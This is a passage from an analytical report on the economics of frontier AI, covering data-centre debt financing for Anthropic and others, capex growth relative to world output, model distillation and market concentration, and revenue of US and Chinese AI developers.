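| A1, repaid before B | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | yes |
| A2, repaid before B | $24 billion | 5.75% | yes |
| B, repaid last | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | no |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. It then pays the A1 and A2 lenders what they are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. The 2.75-point difference between A2 and B comes to $660 million a year on $24 billion. Broadcom's promise accounts for only part of that difference, because the A2 lenders are also repaid before the B lenders.

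Five project companies have borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centres for 1.43 gigawatts of computing equipment. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent the data centres and pass them on to Anthropic. The debt comes to $10.6 billion per gigawatt, about three-quarters of the cost that Epoch AI's estimates imply for everything except the computing hardware. Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying, but the debt for one site, Lake Mariner, still pays 7.75% interest, probably because lenders bear the risk of construction delays.

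Leases also let rich companies put off spending. Meta is paying 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas. Other investors are providing the remaining $33 billion, and Meta will rent the finished buildings from 2028 and 2029. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion in future purchase commitments and another $152 billion in leases that had not begun and similar obligations. Alphabet can no longer easily cancel the purchase commitments, which equal more than four years of its current capex, though some of them cover energy and inventory for resale.

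### Suppliers, shareholders and governments

Broadcom and Google support Anthropic's debts because they profit when it installs more of their chips. When Anthropic went public in November, it raised $91.6 billion in the main offering and another $26.0 billion by selling shares to its suppliers AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and a TSMC subsidiary, according to Anthropic (2026).

Supplier finance makes borrowing cheaper in good times, but it concentrates the risk. If Anthropic could not pay its leases, Broadcom would have to compensate the lenders, and at about the same time it would lose future orders and its Anthropic shares would fall. A bank with no other stake in AI would lose money only on its loans.

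Share sales carry no interest and no repayment date, which suits a company whose future income is hard to predict. SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $75 billion when it went public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX, Alphabet and Anthropic together raised about $278 billion from share sales in one year, including $117.6 billion for Anthropic. That $117.6 billion would pay for almost three years of Anthropic's computing at its third-quarter rate of spending, but only about 14 months if its computing bill kept quadrupling every year and it had no other income.

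Governments help mainly through tax breaks. A 2025 US law lets companies deduct the full cost of new servers in the year they start using them. At the 21% federal rate, a profitable company that buys $100 billion of servers can cut that year's tax by up to $21 billion, compared with $4.2 billion a year if it spread the deduction evenly over five years. The total deduction is the same, but the company gets the cash sooner. A government could also guarantee developers' debts, as Broadcom and Google do now. Private lenders could then lend more, because taxpayers would take on some of their risk.

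### Whether lenders will keep lending

Epoch AI argues that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. Investors lent nearly $50 billion, including $4.5 billion without Broadcom's protection, for a programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. By May 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue was above $47 billion, so it should be able to support much larger loans. Broadcom, Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone want to use the same structure for more than 20 gigawatts of computing by 2028. At the first deal's cost per gigawatt, that would take about $690 billion.

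The case study appeared in August, and much of the lending it describes dates from early 2026. Credit conditions have worsened since then. One sign is the price of credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults. The buyer pays a yearly premium, called the spread, as a percentage of the debt insured. KSL's *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles* reports that by mid-October the five-year spread had reached a record 2.88% for Oracle and was 4.24% for the technology investor SoftBank and above 10% for CoreWeave, which rents out AI data centres.

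A spread s roughly implies a probability of default within five years of

P = 1 − e^(−5s/(1 − r))

where r is the share of the debt that lenders recover after a default. If r is 40%, the probability is 21% for Oracle, 30% for SoftBank and 57% for CoreWeave. An article that Econbrowser's *Insurance for AI Hyperscaler Debt, et al* (2026) quotes puts CoreWeave's above 60%. The true probabilities are probably lower, because sellers of this insurance charge extra for taking the risk.

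CoreWeave owes nearly $50 billion, and the yield on one of its five-year bonds rose from 10% in July to 15% in October. Higher interest rates raise the cost of computing only modestly. Suppose a company borrows the full $44 billion cost of a one-gigawatt data centre, repaying the $30 billion for hardware over five years and the rest over fifteen. Its payments would be about $9.8 billion a year at 10% interest and $11.3 billion at 15%, an increase of 16%. Repaying the principal costs more than the interest because the hardware goes out of date so quickly. Lenders would therefore do far more damage by refusing to lend than by charging a higher rate.

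Some investors think funding for frontier compute is getting closer to its limit. KSL's *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* reports that buyers of highly rated bonds are wary of AI companies but eager for debt from banks and industrial firms. According to 金融界, the investment bank Jefferies sees less willingness to finance AI projects, and its strategist Christopher Wood thinks the spending race may peak in 2026 or at least pause. Brill (2026) argues in *Who pays for the AI revolution?* that credit may determine the pace of AI. The Information, introducing a panel of executives from CoreWeave and two similar companies, calls capital the main bottleneck, ahead of computing. Brill runs bond investments at Invesco and the panellists need loans to grow, so both have reasons to emphasise credit.

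Data-centre construction also faces political risks. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports that technology shares slumped on 5 November, partly because investors feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow building. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk around 30% of the US data-centre capacity expected in 2028. More money would not remove a ban on building, but fear of a ban can make lenders more careful.

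Two weeks later, the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies, mostly in technology, had its worst week since March 2020 because of doubts about the returns on AI investment, according to IANS's *Nasdaq posts worst week since Covid-19 pandemic over AI-linked fears* (2026). But Anthropic completed its record share sale in the same week, and its shares rose on their first day of trading.

So far, the financial strain is on particular firms. CoreWeave may struggle to pay for its next data centre. Insurance on the debts of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia also costs a record amount, but far less than insurance on Oracle's. In October, Amazon told analysts "We can fund this plan" and said it expected to spend meaningfully more in 2027. The weaker firms still matter because frontier developers rent computing power from them. If CoreWeave went bankrupt, another company could buy its existing data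 centres and keep them running, but a stronger company would have to pay for the ones CoreWeave had not yet built.

### How spending turns into computing

A dollar of capex buys more computing each year. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective annually, so if spending grows 70%, new computing grows by a factor of

1.7 × 1.3 = 2.2

The world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025. If performance per dollar improves by a factor of 1.3 a year, tripling the stock every year would require spending to grow by a factor of 2.3 a year (3 ÷ 1.3). Even at Epoch AI's higher estimate of 1.49, spending would have to double every year.

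Some of the growth in spending comes from higher component prices. TrendForce attributed about $25 billion, or 13%, of Microsoft's May capex outlook of $190 billion to more expensive components. If the same share applied to all nine cloud companies, their spending in 2026 would have risen 79% at constant prices, compared with 106% in dollars. Memory is a large part of the problem, since it now makes up 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. If memory prices fall, the same budget will buy more computing, so spending could fall without reducing how much computing companies install.

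### How long the largest developers can outgrow the rest

OpenAI and Anthropic can also grow by taking a larger share of the world's computing. In May, Epoch AI worked through a simple example in which two developers start with 20% of the total and quadruple their computing every year while the world total triples. Their share after t years is

share = 20% × (4/3)^t

Their combined share grows by a third each year, so it doubles in 2.4 years, which Epoch AI rounds to 2.5. Counting from the end of 2025, the two would have 40% in mid-2028 and 80% in late 2030, with little room left to grow faster than the industry.

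Other developers would reach the limit sooner if they grew as fast. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power had a little under half of the world total at the end of 2025. If their share was 45% and each quadrupled its computing power every year, together they would need the world's entire supply before the end of 2028.

The example is probably too generous, because it assumes that the world total keeps tripling. If spending keeps growing 70% a year and new computing 2.2-fold, the total will eventually grow 2.2-fold a year too. Two developers growing fourfold a year would then go from 20% of the total to 80% in 2.3 years, by the spring of 2028. They are more likely to slow down before then, because other customers also bid for chips and would have to give up most of theirs.

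If compute per dollar grew 1.3-fold a year and there were no other source of growth left, quadrupling frontier compute every year would require total spending to roughly triple annually (4 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 3.1). Epoch AI argues that spending could grow this fast from a base of perhaps $1 trillion only if AI dramatically accelerated the economy.

### When spending would reach 1%, 2% and 3% of world output

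The $957 billion that TrendForce expects for 2026 is 0.76% of the IMF's forecast for gross world product, $126 trillion. If spending grows at a rate g and world output at a rate w, it reaches a share S after

t = ln(S ÷ 0.76%) ÷ ln((1 + g)/(1 + w))

years. The table sets w at 5% a year in dollars, close to the IMF's projection for the next few years, and treats the 2026 total as the rate of spending in the middle of that year.

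| Growth in spending a year | 1% | 2% | 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | mid-2028 | late 2033 | late 2036 |
| 40%, close to analysts' forecast for the four largest in 2027 | mid-2027 | late 2029 | early 2031 |
| 60%, TrendForce's forecast for 2027 | early 2027 | late 2028 | late 2029 |
| 70%, the recent trend | early 2027 | mid-2028 | mid-2029 |
| 100%, roughly enough to triple computing | late 2026 | early 2028 | late 2028 |

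Spending will therefore probably pass 1% of world output in 2027, even if growth slows to 40%. The later dates depend much more on the growth rate, and they conflict with Epoch AI's example. If spending doubled every year to keep the world's total computing tripling, it would pass 3% of world output in late 2028, two years before the developers' share of computing reached 80%. So total investment may limit the two developers well before they run out of other customers' computing to take over.

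Faster economic growth would help only a little. If AI raised the growth of world output from 5% to 15% a year, spending that grew 70% a year would reach 3% of world output only about eight months later. The economy would have to grow nearly as fast as spending for the share to stay level.

Spending need not stop at 3% of world output, and Moore's guess that chip sales would hardly exceed 1% shows the risk of picking a round number as the limit. But the world puts only about a quarter of its output into investment of every kind, including houses, roads and factories. At 3% of output, AI data centres would take about an eighth of that investment. If spending on them then grew another 70% a year for two years while total investment kept pace with the economy, their share would reach about a third, and other borrowers would face higher interest rates and building costs.

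### Computing after spending stops growing

A ceiling on spending would slow the growth of computing without stopping it. A company that spends $100 billion a year on chips adds to its stock every year, and the same money buys more computing each time.

Suppose spending has been growing 70% a year and then stays flat, while chips keep getting 30% more cost-effective each year. In the table, the stock of computing is 100 in the last year of growth, with no adjustment for retired chips.

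| Years after the ceiling | Stock with flat spending | Growth over the year | Stock if spending had kept growing 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2.2-fold | 100 |
| 1 | 171 | 1.7-fold | 221 |
| 2 | 264 | 1.5-fold | 488 |
| 3 | 384 | 1.5-fold | 1,079 |
| 5 | 744 | 1.4-fold | 5,270 |

Under the ceiling, computing still grows more than sevenfold in five years, compared with 53-fold without it. If companies retired every chip after five years, it would grow 6.6-fold. Over a longer period, growth settles at 1.3-fold a year, the rate at which chips improve. If the ceiling were set as a share of world output, spending could still grow about 5% a year, and computing would grow 8.7-fold in five years before subtracting retired chips.

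A fall in spending would be worse, but even if spending halved and stayed at that level, the stock of computing power would still grow about fourfold in five years, or a little over threefold after subtracting retired chips. Companies that had borrowed in expectation of faster growth might fail, but their creditors would own the chips.

Frontier developers would feel the change sooner than these totals suggest, because they are used to quadrupling their computing every year. Epoch AI does not expect progress to stop, since chips would keep improving and developers can research and train new models with a fixed amount of computing. A developer could also move chips from serving customers to research, though it would give up revenue. But with total spending flat, a developer could keep expanding its computing much faster than the overall supply grows only by taking computing from competitors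 or other users.

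## How a trained model differs from a fab as an investment

A trained model loses its value much faster than a fab, and rivals can reproduce much of what it does for far less than it cost. Following close behind the leader is therefore easier than in chipmaking. But these differences don't make leading any cheaper, and they give the leader less time to earn its money back. They therefore favour having more companies just behind the frontier, though not necessarily more at it.

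| Property | Fab | Trained model | The difference favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful life | decades, on older processes | months at the frontier | easier entry, but a higher yearly cost |
| Renting | a manufacturer has to own its fab | a developer can rent computing | more firms |
| Copying | each wafer goes to one customer | one model serves any number of customers | fewer firms |
| Imitation | know-how is hard to transfer | rivals can learn from papers, downloads and outputs | more followers, perhaps fewer leaders |
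| Price of a given capability | transistors have probably stopped getting cheaper on large AI chips | falls about 13-fold a year | more followers |

### How long each asset earns

A fab keeps earning long after it leaves the leading edge, and that income helps its owner to pay for the next one.

A model can lose its lead within weeks. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks, standard tests of what models can do, into one index. Between September 2024 and April 2025, four reasoning models set successive records on it: OpenAI's o1-mini and o1, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI's o3. The first three held the record for 96, 104 and 16 days.

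Customers switch to new models almost as fast. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. The ten most used models at the end of 2025 had only 20% of the market four months earlier, and none of them existed ten months earlier.

Suppose a $700 million training run produces a model that sells well for eight months. The developer has to recover 12.5% of the cost each month. A company that spreads the cost of a $20 billion fab over five years has to recover 1.7% a month, and can keep selling older chips afterwards.

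The leader earns little from last year's model, so it has to pay for the next one much as a newcomer would, though it keeps its staff, its data and what it learned from its experiments. This partly helps newcomers, but every firm has to pay again within the year, and a higher yearly cost means that a market of a given size can support fewer firms.

The data centre lasts longer than the models. Its chips do go out of date. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times more cost-effective than the P100 was in 2016. But this matters less in a shortage. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* notes that rents have been rising even for Nvidia's Hopper chips, which date from 2022. The data centre is something like a fab as an investment, but the model developer often doesn't own it.

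### Renting instead of owning

MiniMax rents all of its research computing and Z.ai rents most of it, according to Denain and Wu, much as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Like fabless chip companies, these developers don't own the plant where their product is made, but they still make the model themselves, whereas a fabless company has another firm manufacture its chips.

Renting also makes it cheaper for a developer to quit. The owner can rent the same chips to a competitor, so the computing is a sunk cost only until the contract ends. The developer can't recover what it has already spent on experiments.

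Renting computing power favours a larger number of firms and speeds up entry. xAI had a model in the top three within 17 months of its founding. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) takes this as a sign that the market is open to anyone willing to spend enough. A chipmaker, by contrast, needs five to seven years to develop a process and reach high-volume production.

The comparison with foundries has two weaknesses. TSMC sells no chips of its own, but Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop models that compete with those of their cloud customers. In 2024 Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, could use its position to strangle OpenAI. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* cites an estimate that three companies had 74% of the global cloud market in 2023.

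The other weakness is that there may be no chips to rent. Nvidia and the hyperscalers hold multi-year contracts with TSMC and the memory makers, and Silicon Continent argues that a newcomer could not match these contracts in a reasonable time. AI chips took 9% of TSMC's N3 output in 2025, and the essay gives projections of 60% for 2026 and 90% for 2027. In such a shortage, a small developer may have to pay much more than a large one that signed early.

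### One model, any number of customers

A chipmaker that doubles its orders needs nearly twice the capacity. A developer trains a model once and can run as many copies as it has chips for. Korinek and Vipra divide the cost into a large fixed cost for training, a smaller fixed cost for adapting the model to each field, and a low running cost. If F is the fixed cost and v the cost of serving one unit of demand, then serving Q units costs

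C(Q) = F + vQ

Two firms that split the same customers each pay F. An industry is a natural monopoly if one firm can always supply the market more cheaply than two.

OpenAI spent about $16 billion on computing in 2025, roughly half of it on research and training. Two companies like that would spend $32 billion between them, but one company with a single research programme could serve all their customers for $24 billion, or 25% less. TSMC spent $29.8 billion on capex and $6.4 billion on research in 2024. Two such chipmakers could merge their research but would still need both sets of fabs, so they would save at most 9%. Judged by this saving alone, AI should end up with fewer firms than chipmaking.

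Prices seem to reflect the advantage of size. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that models that cost 1% more to train are priced only 0.43% higher. A model that cost ten times as much to train would then sell for about 2.7 times as much, and its developer would need many more customers to recover the extra cost.

Developers would find it even harder to recover the fixed cost F if their models were interchangeable. Companies that sell identical products undercut each other until the price covers only the running cost, which leaves nothing to pay back F. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and Korinek and Vipra thought the market was close to it in late 2024. On a leaderboard where users vote for the better of two answers, OpenAI's best model had only a 57.7% chance of beating the best model from fourth-placed Anthropic.

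But the later sales data suggest that customers do see a difference. Demirer and colleagues found that no model led in every kind of use, and that Anthropic's new Sonnet models took customers mostly from older Sonnet models. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* cites work by Fradkin and coauthors that found the same pattern for new models in general. If a new model mainly replaces its own predecessor, several developers can charge enough to recover their fixed costs, even if one company could serve the whole market for less.

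### Imitation and distillation

A rival can buy a chip and take it apart without learning how to make it with a good yield. Money alone does not help much either, as China's failed fab projects showed.

AI methods spread more easily. According to Denain and Wu, they spread through publications and rumours, analysis of how a rival's model behaves, training on its output, or just the knowledge that something is possible. Some developers also release open models, whose parameters anyone can download. The best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

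Training on another model's output is called distillation. Anthropic says MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its model Claude. OpenAI charged about $10 per million tokens of GPT-4o output in 2024. At that price, 13 million exchanges would have cost $1.3 million even if each ran to 10,000 tokens. That is less than 1% of the $141 million MiniMax spent on research computing in a year.

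What this does to the market is the subject of Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026), in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* In their model, a follower buys n tokens from the leader and trains a model of quality

q₂ = q_max − k/nᵗ

where k and t describe how well it learns, with t between 0 and 1. More tokens always help, but each one helps less than the last. A user who values quality at s gains sq − p from a model of quality q and price p, and picks whichever model offers more.

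Suppose the leader's model has quality 10 and price 4, and users' s is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Alone, the leader serves everyone with s above 0.4, or 60% of users. A follower then distils a model of quality 5, for which the most profitable price is 1. Users with s above 0.6 stay with the leader, those between 0.2 and 0.6 choose the follower, and the rest buy nothing. The share of users who buy a model rises to 80%, but the share served by the leader, which paid for the original research, falls to 40%. Its sales revenue falls by a third, before counting what the follower paid for tokens.

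Sen and colleagues look at two remedies. If the leader can detect distillation reliably, a large enough penalty stops it, but the leader may then charge monopoly prices. If it can't, the leader can distil its own model and sell the cheap version. That can drive the follower out, though prices stay lower than under the penalty.

The follower in this model can never overtake the leader. This is an assumption, and it makes sense for a company that only copies. But a company that distils from several leaders and also does its own research might get ahead, at least in some fields.

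### The falling price of a given capability

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). Roodman and Bye tracked the cheapest way to reach various scores on five benchmarks over three years. In early 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

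The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. At the initial rate, work that costs $1 at launch costs 34 cents three months later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a developer can briefly charge a premium for something nobody else offers, until competition and better technology bring the price down.

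Other measures differ a lot. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that prices fell 3.2-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 24.5-fold on another. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or only about twofold a year. The OECD tracks the whole market, while Roodman and Bye look for the cheapest model that can reach each score, which many buyers do not use.

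These are all prices for running models, and they apply to abilities that some model already has. To lead, a developer has to pay to reach a score that no model has reached. Cheaper chips and better methods help there too, but developers use the savings to train a stronger model. A company could match its own model from last year for a fraction of the original cost, but it would no longer be leading.

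Customers have so far favored stronger models. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid per token stayed roughly constant while the price of any given ability fell sharply, because buyers switched to better models. Open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores, yet they never accounted for more than 30% of tokens. If open and closed models were otherwise alike, 30% of tokens at a tenth of the price would be about 4% of spending.

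Frontier companies can also sell the cheap models themselves. Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models are less of a threat than they look, because frontier companies' own models get cheaper at each level of performance. In the science test, for example, both models came from OpenAI.

### A leader and a follower one year behind

Let F be what the leader's latest training run cost, g the factor by which the cost of leading rises each year, and h the factor by which the cost of training a model of fixed ability falls. A follower L years behind has to match a model that cost F/g^L when it was new and has since become h^L times cheaper to train, so

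follower's cost = F ÷ (g × h)^L

Epoch AI puts g at 3.5. The value of h is much less certain because the 13-fold fall is in the price of running models, and the cost of training may not have fallen as fast. The table uses F = $1 billion and L = 1.

| Assumption | h | Follower's run | Leader's cost ÷ follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only chips get cheaper | 1.49 | $192 million | 5 |
| Chips and methods both improve | 4 | $71 million | 14 |
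| Training gets cheaper as fast as running | 13 | $22 million | 46 |

Some estimates of h are higher still. The LessWrong post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gives one in its title. A commenter calculates 16- to 26-fold from some of the post's figures and considers even that too high for improvements in methods alone. I have not found a firm basis for any one value, so the middle row is only an illustration.

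Final runs were only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, so a leader with a $1 billion run might spend $10 billion on research computing in all. The follower in the middle row would spend about $316 million if final runs made up 22.6% of its research computing, as they did at MiniMax, or $580 million if they made up 12.3%, as they did at Z.ai.

Suppose the leader keeps 60% of its revenue after running costs and the follower, which has to charge less, keeps 20%. The leader then needs $16.7 billion in revenue to pay for its research, while a follower with MiniMax's ratio needs only $1.6 billion. A market too small for a second leader could still support several such followers.

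But the follower's target keeps moving. To stay one year behind, it has to increase its spending 3.5-fold a year as well, and in the middle row its run will cost $1 billion in just over two years. If it keeps its budget flat instead, the gap grows each year by

ln g ÷ (ln g + ln h)

years, which is almost six months at h = 4 and four months at h = 13. Imitation makes it much cheaper to follow, but a follower whose revenue does not grow will still fall behind.

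### Theories of concentration

Economists' expectations have changed with the market. When Korinek and Vipra wrote the first draft of *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* in September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. In the version they presented the following spring (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), they still expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards concentration. By November 2024, 16 developers had surpassed the original GPT-4, and Korinek and Vipra described competition as fierce. They still argued that rising costs were rapidly reducing the number of firms a market of a given size could support. But the market was growing too, and they could not say whether it would grow faster than costs.

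*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) disputes the case for concentration, particularly the version made by the legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman. Goldstein and Salib argue that training a model as good as the leader's is cheap six months later, and they expect this to remain true indefinitely. They cite DeepSeek's figure of $294,000 for training its best-known model, which excludes the cost of the earlier model it started from. Their argument works well for followers, but is less useful for judging how many companies can lead. A follower's costs also still rise if it wants to stay the same distance behind the leader.

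Researchers disagree about whether user data will push the industry towards monopoly. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which more use produces more data, which improves the model and attracts more users. If this loop is strong enough relative to how quickly data goes out of date, the industry tips towards a natural monopoly. The paper predicts that training on human feedback and on AI-generated data will make the loop that strong. Goldstein and Salib think reinforcement learning has the opposite effect, because models now improve mainly by practising on problems that engineers set up, which requires no users. Korinek and Vipra also doubted that user data was the main source of improvement.

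The market data fit Goldstein and Salib better so far. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* uses the standard index of concentration, which adds up the squares of the companies' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, equivalent to going from about two equal firms to about five. The paper calls the 2026 level moderately concentrated, but the 2023 US merger guidelines class anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated, and the top four companies still had 81% of the market. By the OECD's count, the number of developers offering the best performance at some price rose from two to eight in three years, but that includes makers of cheap models as well as the leaders.

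Korinek and Vipra describe a way the leader's advantage could still grow, which these data would be slow to show. A developer with better models can use them to build the next ones faster. It would also have a reason to keep its best model for its own research or sell it only to selected customers, a risk the OECD also raises. Followers cannot distil a model they have no access to, so they would lose one of their cheapest ways of catching up just as the leader was speeding up.

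## Whether rising training costs are reducing the number of frontier developers

The number of frontier developers has not clearly fallen as training costs have risen. Counting developers by the size of their training runs gives about two in 2020, three at the end of 2023 and at least five in late 2026. Counting them by how close their models come to the best one gives one or two until 2023 and probably three now. Revenue is much more concentrated than these counts suggest. OpenAI and Anthropic earn roughly ten times as much from AI as the six leading Chinese developers combined.

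### Two ways to count

Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) includes among frontier developers both the companies with the most computing power and those with less whose models are still globally competitive. The answer to whether the number of frontier developers is falling differs between the two groups.

A developer meets the first definition of a frontier developer if it has trained a model with more than 10% of the computing used in the largest training run to date. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) applies the same cutoff to models and finds that a median of three models a year have exceeded it historically. A developer meets the second definition if its best model is at least as capable as the world's best model was six months earlier. A looser version allows twelve months.

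| Definition | End of 2020 | End of 2023 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of the largest run's computing | 2 | 3 | at least 5 |
| Matches the best model of six months earlier | 1 | 1 or 2 | probably 3 |
| Matches the best model of twelve months earlier | about 3 | about 10 | about 10 |

These counts are approximate because many developers never published how much compute they used for training, so outsiders had to estimate it. In 2020 the largest language model by training compute was OpenAI's GPT-3, at about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and Google was the only other developer that had trained models with more than a tenth as much.

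The number of frontier developers in 2023 depends on the month, because the threshold is a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. In November the largest run was GPT-4's, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Six developers had passed a tenth of that, namely OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, the start-up Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute, a state-funded laboratory in Abu Dhabi. In December Google announced Gemini Ultra, which used an estimated 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and only OpenAI, Google and Inflection had passed a tenth of that. The current count of five is therefore two more than in December 2023 but one fewer than in November.

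Too few figures on 2026 training runs are public, so the table uses each developer's total computing. At the end of 2025, xAI had the least of the five large American developers, and Epoch AI estimates that it had 35% as much as OpenAI. Using all its chips, xAI could have completed a training run the size of Grok 4's, 351 million chip-hours, in about 24 days, so all five pass easily. ByteDance and Alibaba might also pass, but Epoch AI's estimates cover only American companies.

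Anthropic, OpenAI and Google probably qualify on capability. In May, Epoch AI judged Google DeepMind to be behind the other two at autonomous coding tasks but still competitive. The best Chinese models just miss the six-month window, trailing American ones by an average of seven months, according to an Epoch AI analysis that The Decoder cites. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts open models six to seven months behind at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. The leading open model on that measure is GLM-5.3, from China's Z.ai. Widening the window by a month or two would add at least one Chinese developer, and widening it to a year would probably add half a dozen.

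### Inflection and Adept

Inflection raised $1.3 billion in 2023 and trained one of the largest models of that year. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of its staff, including two of its three founders, and paid about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Inflection then turned to selling AI services to businesses. That June, Amazon hired the chief executive and many employees of Adept, a smaller start-up that was building models to operate software.

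Adept gave cost as one reason it stopped building its own models, saying that continuing would have meant spending much of its attention on raising money. Inflection had more money but little revenue, since its chatbot was free. The $1.3 billion it had raised would have covered about three months of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024.

Microsoft and Amazon already had plenty of computing power. They were paying for people who knew how to train large models, and they hired them without buying the companies they worked for. Britain's competition authority decided that Microsoft's hiring from Inflection counted as a merger, but cleared it in September 2024 because Inflection was not a strong competitor.

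Only Inflection left the frontier by the first definition, because Adept had never trained a model close to the scale of the largest. Inflection's exit supports the idea that cost drives developers out, but it had so little income that it would have been unlikely to survive even at much lower costs.

### xAI becomes a landlord

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, acquired xAI early in 2026, as Neowin's *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus Supercomputer to solve Claude compute crunch* (2026) reports. In May, SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, xAI's first large data centre, to Anthropic. Anthropic put the capacity at more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 Nvidia chips.

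Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, with a lower fee for the first two months, according to the SpaceX share prospectus that Willison (2026) quotes. The total is nearly $45 billion (Bloomberg, 2026). But either company can cancel with 90 days' notice, so only about $3.75 billion is firmly committed at any time.

The price looks high. The fee covers Colossus 1, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100 chips, and an undisclosed part of Colossus 2, xAI's newer data centre. If it covered only Colossus 1, the price would be $5.70 per H100-hour, nearly twice the top of the range that Denain and Wu use. The true price is lower, but for it to be $3, the part of Colossus 2 would have to be nearly as powerful as Colossus 1.

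Musk said he was willing to lease Colossus 1 because xAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. The prospectus says the company is training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2. SpaceX is therefore still a frontier developer, though it now supplies computing capacity to one of its strongest competitors.

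SpaceX could clearly afford to use the chips itself. It invested $19.6 billion across all its businesses in the third quarter (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). Its AI division took in $7.56 billion, nearly three times as much as in the previous quarter, and three months of Anthropic's full rent would be half of that. SpaceX seems to have had more computing power than its own AI products could use profitably. Intel and Samsung had a similar problem when they could pay for new fabs but lacked the customers to fill them.

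### Chinese developers on a tenth of the revenue

An October 2026 report by Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. 张, in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, gives the report's figures for each company, all as annual rates:

| Developer | AI revenue |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion |
| OpenAI | $40 billion |
| ByteDance | $4 billion |
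| Alibaba | $2.4 billion |
| Z.ai | $1.8 billion |
| Moonshot | $1 billion |
| DeepSeek | $1 billion |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion |

The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mostly cover sales of access to their models. They leave out indirect revenue, such as when AI attracts more customers to Alibaba's cloud business, which had $7.1 billion in revenue in the second quarter. DeepSeek's revenue is uncertain. China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) cites an estimate of $0.5 billion by the research firm Rhodium Group, half of Epoch AI's estimate.

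Chinese models are much more popular than one would expect from these revenues. At one point in mid-July, the five most used models on the marketplace OpenRouter were all Chinese, according to Fortune (2026). Their developers earn little from this use, partly because they charge low prices and partly because anyone can download an open model and sell access to it.

Z.ai released GLM 5.3 Flash in August and offered it on OpenRouter at half price. A day later, twelve other companies were selling the same model, and by mid-September 26 were, eight of them at lower prices than Z.ai's. Total use of the model rose 17%, but Z.ai's share of it fell from 88% to 22% in twenty days. Epoch AI estimates that only about 8% of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models goes to DeepSeek.

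Moonshot is trying to change this. Under the licence for its Kimi K3 model, released in July, companies that sell access to models and earn more than $20 million a year must sign a separate commercial agreement. The licence may be hard to enforce because US copyright law generally requires a human author, and an automated process produces a model's parameters.

Investors are covering the gap for now. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised about 9 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) in 2025 and 179 billion yuan ($27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). Anthropic's share sale raised more than four times the companies' combined total for those eight months.

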